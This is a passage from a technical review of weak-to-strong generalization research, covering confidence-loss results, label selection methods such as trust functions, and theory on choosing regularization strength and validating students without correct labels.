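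Those p-values are surprisingly high for 16 wins out of 21. A fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. Both of EleutherAI's tests account for the size of each difference, so the drops must have tended to be larger than the gains. The confidence loss may therefore help slightly on most datasets like these and do more harm on a few. EleutherAI also points out that the original experiments found little effect at this scale, so its result doesn't contradict the large gains for GPT-4.

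*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the loss on a larger student, Qwen-14B, with two supervisors. The last column of the table shows the paper's own method, which trains the student on its own answers only where a classifier predicts they are right.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Own answers where probably right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
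| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% |

With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on SciQ but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on BoolQ, leaving the student worse than its supervisor. The same student gained from the loss on BoolQ when it had a better supervisor, so the student's knowledge alone doesn't explain the failure. A likely explanation is that GPT-2's labels taught the student a poor version of the task early in training, which the loss then preserved. The paper also compares four other modified losses, and none of the five performed best in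 more than two of the six cases.

Results elsewhere are mixed, and the effects are mostly small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on product reviews and medical exam questions, often with a supervisor trained on a different kind of data. The confidence loss did worse than plain training in six of seven comparisons, though never by more than 0.6 points. On ImageNet it raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3%. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for students from the GPT-2 family. That experiment used an α of only 0.2 because its batches were small and the confidence term could have made training unstable.

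None of these later tests reproduces the jump from 0.25 to 0.8. They also cover a much narrower range of model sizes than the original experiment, so the loss may need a very capable student to produce a gain that large.

### When the student's own beliefs are wrong

A simplified version of the idea shows why a penalty on predictions might keep more ability than a limit on weights. Suppose the student has its own initial answer g to each question, which stays fixed, and training chooses the new answer s that minimises

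(s − w)² + μ(s − g)²

The solution is a weighted average:

s = (w + μg)/(1 + μ)

If the supervisor and the student both start out right, the new answer is right no matter how large μ is. A ridge penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it shrinks correct coefficients along with mistaken ones. A frozen or low-rank student may be unable to express the correct answer.

Where one of them is wrong, the student's error is the weighted average of the two errors. If these errors are uncorrelated, with mean squares A for the supervisor and B for the student's initial answers, then

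student's error = (A + μ²B)/(1 + μ)²

With A = B = 1 and μ = 1, the error is 0.5, half of what either source would give alone. But if the student starts with the same mistakes as its supervisor, averaging leaves the error at 1. A misconception that appears throughout human writing could easily be such a shared mistake.

If the initial answers are bad, with B at 4 and μ still at 1, the error is 1.25, which is higher than the supervisor's. Reducing μ to 0.25 lowers the error to 0.8, so even bad initial answers can help if they get little enough weight. Choosing that weight requires knowing how wrong both the initial answers and the supervisor are.

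In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, AI agents devised a method that combines the supervisor's labels with the student's own preferences. The untrained student first chooses between two chat replies, under several prompts and with the replies in both orders. The method then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and weighs the two sources by Bayes' rule, so the student's preference counts for more where the supervisor seems unreliable. The student trains on the combined labels, which are updated twice as it improves. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best method the researchers had tuned by hand.

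On a production model, however, the same method gained only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think this was because the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect that better questioning would have drawn out stronger ones. Another of the agents' methods relied heavily on the untrained student's answers. It worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those answers were much worse.

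EleutherAI relied on the student more directly. It trained a student on weak labels, had that student relabel the training data, and trained a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on the new labels. The idea was that even if the second student imitated the first perfectly, it would be no worse. Performance had not consistently improved after two rounds. Because both students start from the same model, the second can presumably represent any mistake the first makes. The first student had also already been trained with the confidence loss, which may have left less to gain.

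### Selecting labels instead

Another option is to discard the labels that are probably wrong and leave the student's training method unchanged. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about, and found that this helped only when the labels were very bad. It was useful at around 60% label accuracy, but the benefit had gone by 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to recognise correct labels from the supervisor's internal activations. The network learns from one dataset with correct answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on another, and the student trains on the highest-scoring labels. The table gives accuracy for some of their students. Within each row, every trained student had the same number of labels.

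| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
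| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge and mathematics, trusted labels did about as well as correct ones. On chess they did clearly better for the Qwen3 student, but left the OLMo2 student 13 points short. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which is like PGR but measures improvement over the untrained student instead of over the supervisor. For the first row, recovery is 12% with unfiltered labels and 96% with trusted ones. Because the supervisor scores only 43.1%, the corresponding PGRs are 0.83 and 0.99. The PGR of 0.83 looks respectable even though training on unfiltered labels barely improved the student.

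Selecting labels can also make the student less capable, because the labels that look trustworthy tend to belong to easy questions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions it answered consistently. On a set of school problems, this raised the PGR of Llama 3 70B from 0.07 to 0.99, though the gap between supervisor and ceiling was under 6 points. Stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point the students got worse. The average difficulty of the questions had fallen from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability had fallen from 10.8% to 4.3%.

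Shi and colleagues had the trained student answer the discarded questions and recovered those it answered consistently, using its answers as labels. Training a fresh student on both the retained and recovered questions raised the score further, from 80.3% to 81.5% on the school problems. Unlike EleutherAI's retraining, this method used the student's answers only where the supervisor had been unsure.

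Trust functions depend on having correct answers for a similar task. They transferred from one multiple-choice dataset to another but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. If the supervisor makes a kind of mistake that the labelled dataset doesn't contain, the network may be unable to detect it. The method also uses the supervisor's activations, which are available from a small model but not from a person.

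## How can the strength of a limit be chosen without correct labels?

Every limit has a setting that somebody must choose, such as the rank of an adapter, the size of a penalty or the time to stop training. The usual method is validation, which means training a student at each setting, scoring each one on held-out examples and keeping the best. But if the weak supervisor also labelled the held-out examples, validation favours the student that best predicts the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

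### Validating on weak labels

In the review example, the correct score is 2a + b and the supervisor gives 2.5a + b + c. Validation on weak labels ranks students by their misfit to those labels, so it selects the student with all three features, which has a misfit of 0 because it copies the supervisor exactly. That student is no better than the supervisor. The student with only a and b is rejected because its misfit is 1, although its true error is a fifth of the selected student's. With more weak labels, validation would be more certain to select the wrong student.

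Weak labels are a better guide when the mistakes are random. If the supervisor flips each yes-or-no label with probability η, a student with true accuracy A matches a share η + (1 − 2η)A of the labels. With 30% of labels flipped, students that are 80% and 90% accurate match 62% and 66% of the labels. These scores understate the students' accuracy and the gap between them, but still rank them correctly. Weak validation labels can therefore show that a student has begun to memorise random mistakes, but not that it has learned a systematic error.

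Burns and colleagues used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training on their language tasks. Stopping at the best point according to correct labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher. That ideal stopping point beat training to the end by the 15 points mentioned earlier, so stopping with weak labels gave roughly a third of the possible benefit. The true share may be slightly larger, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck, which inflates the result for ideal stopping.

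*Weaker Than You Think* (2023) reports a larger difference for several methods of learning from weak labels. Every method produced models more accurate than the weak labels when correct labels were used to choose the model, but the models were barely more accurate than the weak labels when those were used to choose instead.

### Subtracting the misfit

Charikar and colleagues suggest instead choosing the student with the smallest value of the supervisor's error minus the misfit. By the misfit theorem, the student's error is at most this difference if the student can express the truth. They proposed the rule for choosing among students trained by different supervisors, and tried it on their molecule datasets with eight supervisors per dataset.

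| Dataset | Error of the student the rule chose | Error of the best student | Error of the largest supervisor's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 5.00 | 3.84 | 4.78 |

The rule found the best student on two datasets and the fourth best on FreeSolv. But always using the largest supervisor would have done as well or better on all three, so these results are weak evidence for the rule.

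The rule also requires knowing the supervisor's true error, and measuring that usually requires correct labels. Anyone who has those labels could use them to score the students directly. The rule is more useful if the supervisor's error is already known, perhaps from an earlier test on the same kind of input.

The difference between the supervisor's error and the student's misfit works badly for choosing a limit. All the candidates have the same supervisor, so the supervisor's error is the same for each, and the student with the largest misfit has the smallest difference.

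| Features the student can use | Misfit | Supervisor's error − misfit | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| a and b | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a only | 2 | −0.75 | 1.25 |

Validation on weak labels selects the top row, the misfit rule selects the bottom row, and neither student gains anything. The misfit rule fails because the student with only a cannot represent the truth.

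The −0.75 at least reveals a problem, since a squared error can't be negative. But discarding negative values doesn't fix the rule. If the supervisor gave warm wording a weight of 3.5 instead of 2.5, the three differences would all be positive (3.25, 2.25 and 1.25), and the rule would still select the student with only a, whose true error would be 3.25.

### The same observations can fit a gain or a loss

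Li and Cai prove that we can't in general tell from unlabelled data whether a student has gained. For a least-squares student, the gain is the misfit minus 2E[t(w − s)]. We can observe the supervisor w and the student s, but not the truth t.

In their example, u, z and v are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor gives 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z and has a misfit of 1. The truth could be either of two functions:

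| | Truth is 0.5u + v | Truth is −0.5u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor minus truth | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The inputs, weak labels and student are identical in the two columns. The student loses by dropping v if the truth is 0.5u + v, because the supervisor has v exactly right, but gains if the truth is −0.5u − v, because the supervisor has the sign of v wrong. Without correct labels, no procedure for telling whether the student gained can do better than a coin flip on whichever truth it handles worse. Unlimited unlabelled data and any number of extra students don't help.

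This supervisor is terrible, since always answering 0 would have an error of only 1.25 in either case. But another of Li and Cai's examples shows that the problem can also arise with a sensible supervisor. The truth is now either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. The supervisor has trained on unlimited correct labels but can use only u, so it answers u. Its error is 5 in both cases, which is better than the 6 for always answering 0. The student can give only multiples of u − v + 2z, and it learns one sixth of that.

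The student's error is about 4.83 if the truth contains +2z and 7.5 if it contains −2z, so the student either narrowly beats its supervisor or does much worse. In both cases, the misfit is 5/6 and the approximation floor is 10/3. Even someone who knew the supervisor's exact error and the floor could not tell the two cases apart. The misfit rule puts the student's error at about 4.17 in both.

An outside estimate of the floor can sometimes help. If the floor is at most F and the misfit is M, Li and Cai's results imply that the gain lies between

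M − 2√(FM) and M + 2√(FM)

In the example with the terrible supervisor, M and F are both 1, so the gain can range from −1 to 3, and these endpoints are the two gains in the table. The gain must be positive if the misfit is more than four times the largest possible floor. Training the same kind of head on similar tasks with correct labels might give a reasonable estimate of F. But applying that estimate to the new task would be an assumption, and the student's disagreements with its supervisor can't confirm it.

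### What a few correct labels add

The unknown part of the gain is a single average, E[t(w − s)], which we can estimate from a small random sample of correctly labelled examples. We multiply each correct label by the difference between supervisor and student, w − s, and average the products. With the terrible supervisor, that difference is v. If the labels are free of noise, each product is 0.5 or 1.5 when the truth is 0.5u + v, and −0.5 or −1.5 when it is −0.5u − v, so one label is enough to distinguish the two truths.

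The same approach works for choosing between two limits. For students s₁ and s₂,

error of s₁ − error of s₂ = E[s₁²] − E[s₂²] − 2E[t(s₁ − s₂)]

In the review example, let s₁ be the student with features a and b, and s₂ the student with only a. They differ by b, so the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × (the true weight of b). The student with b is better if that weight is more than 0.5. We need correct labels only to estimate this one number, however many features the students have.

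The number of labels needed depends on the margin, which is how far the gain is from zero, and on how much the products vary from example to example. By one of Li and Cai's bounds, this many labels are enough to tell which of m candidate students gain and which lose, with probability at least 1 − δ:

n > 8 × (τ²/γ²) × ln(2m/δ)

γ is the smallest margin and τ measures the variation. With τ = 1, a margin of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, testing one student takes about 120 labels. Halving the margin raises this to about 470, while testing 20 students raises it to about 215.

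In the simulations, going from 2 to 256 comparisons raised the number of labels needed from 175 to 749 when the comparisons were unrelated. When all the comparisons depended on the same unknown average, the number of labels stayed at around 100 to 110. Nearby settings of a penalty give similar students, so tuning a limit is probably closer to the second case, which needs fewer labels.

Most of the theory assumes a linear student with settings fixed in advance. A student is linear if training it on a blend of two sets of labels gives the same blend of the two students trained on each set. A linear head with a fixed ridge penalty or stopping time meets this condition, but a fully finetuned network generally doesn't, and neither does a head whose penalty is retuned for each new set of labels. Li and Cai's results on selection address how to weight several supervisors, not how tightly to limit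 a student, and all their experiments are synthetic.

Comparing finished students is less demanding, because the formula for the difference in error holds for any two students trained without the correct labels. However, the formula assumes squared error, and a random sample can miss rare cases. If the supervisor's worst mistakes affect 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 labeled inputs has a 37% chance of including none of them.

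For yes-or-no questions, it can be more efficient to label only those on which the student and supervisor disagree, because exactly one of them is right each time. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, they disagreed on 170, and the student was right on 135 of those. Someone who labeled 20 of the 170 at random would find the student right on most of them more than 99% of the time. The same method works for comparing two students with different limits.

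### How published experiments chose their settings

Researchers usually have correct labels for their test tasks, and many have used them. Burns and colleagues say they checked their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods. To avoid choosing methods that suited only those tests, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks. They tuned training settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets.

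This precaution matters because trying many settings produces false successes. If 32 limits make no difference and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test for improvement, the chance that at least one passes is about 81%. Li and Cai simulated 32 comparisons with no gain and found that ordinary confidence intervals were unreliable when the results influenced which comparison to report. The intervals remained valid if they were widened to allow for all 32 comparisons, or if the final check used a fresh set of labels.

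Researchers could also choose a limit by tuning it on tasks with known answers, then using the same setting on a task without them. This works only if the best setting carries over. The confidence loss helped the largest students but slightly harmed smaller ones, which is discouraging. The probes that EleutherAI tested also had no setting that was clearly best across datasets.

EleutherAI concludes from this inconsistency that people supervising a superhuman model would need some equivalent of a validation set. Even if the student learned the right thing, somebody would have to verify it with a signal "more reliable than naive human supervision". A second sample of ordinary human judgements wouldn't be enough, because it would probably contain the same systematic errors as the training labels.

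Li and Cai make this point mathematically. If the supposedly correct labels have an unknown bias that depends on the input, collecting more of them reveals only the truth plus the bias. Experts who spend days on each answer might provide a better check, but they would have to check hard questions as well as easy ones, because a limit that looks best on questions people can answer may not be best on the rest.

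### Tuning or training?

Someone who has correct labels could train the student on them instead of using them to tune the limit. *Weaker Than You Think* found that the best recent methods for learning from weak labels, which relied on correct labels for validation, did no better than a simple model finetuned on those correct labels alone.

Tuning has the advantage when correct labels are very scarce, because choosing one setting takes less information than learning a task. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) tested a method that keeps only the weak labels that look most reliable. Choosing what share to keep with 100 random validation examples gave broadly the same benefit as using the full validation sets, which averaged over 2,500 examples. Performance did fall with the smaller sample, mostly because it made choosing which saved version of the model to use less reliable.

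Early stopping requires choosing among saved versions of a model. With 100 correct labels, the measured accuracy of a student that is 80% accurate has a standard error of 4 points, so the best version is hard to identify if the versions differ by only a point or two. Testing them all on the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

Li and Cai estimate where the advantage shifts from tuning to training. Suppose we use n correct labels to choose the best blend of two students that have learned from weak labels. If the labels have noise of variance σ² and the best possible blend has an error of R, the blend we choose has an expected error of

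R + (σ² + R)/(n − 2)

Training on the correct labels alone gives an error of at least about σ²d/n, where d is roughly the number of feature directions that the task depends on. Both formulas assume that the features are Gaussian and that the student can express the truth. Suppose σ² = 1, R = 0.25 and d = 200. With 400 labels, blending gives an error of about 0.25 and training gives at least 0.5. With 2,000 labels, training could get as low as 0.1, while blending stays at about 0.25 because it can't remove the mistakes that both students share. The two errors are about equal at 800 labels.

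So tuning is the better use of correct labels when they are few, the task is complicated, and the weakly trained students are already fairly good. The comparison leaves out combined approaches, such as training the student on weak labels first and then correcting it with the correct ones. This comparison is the main evidence from 2025 or 2026 on this choice, and it comes from theory and simulations, not from language models.
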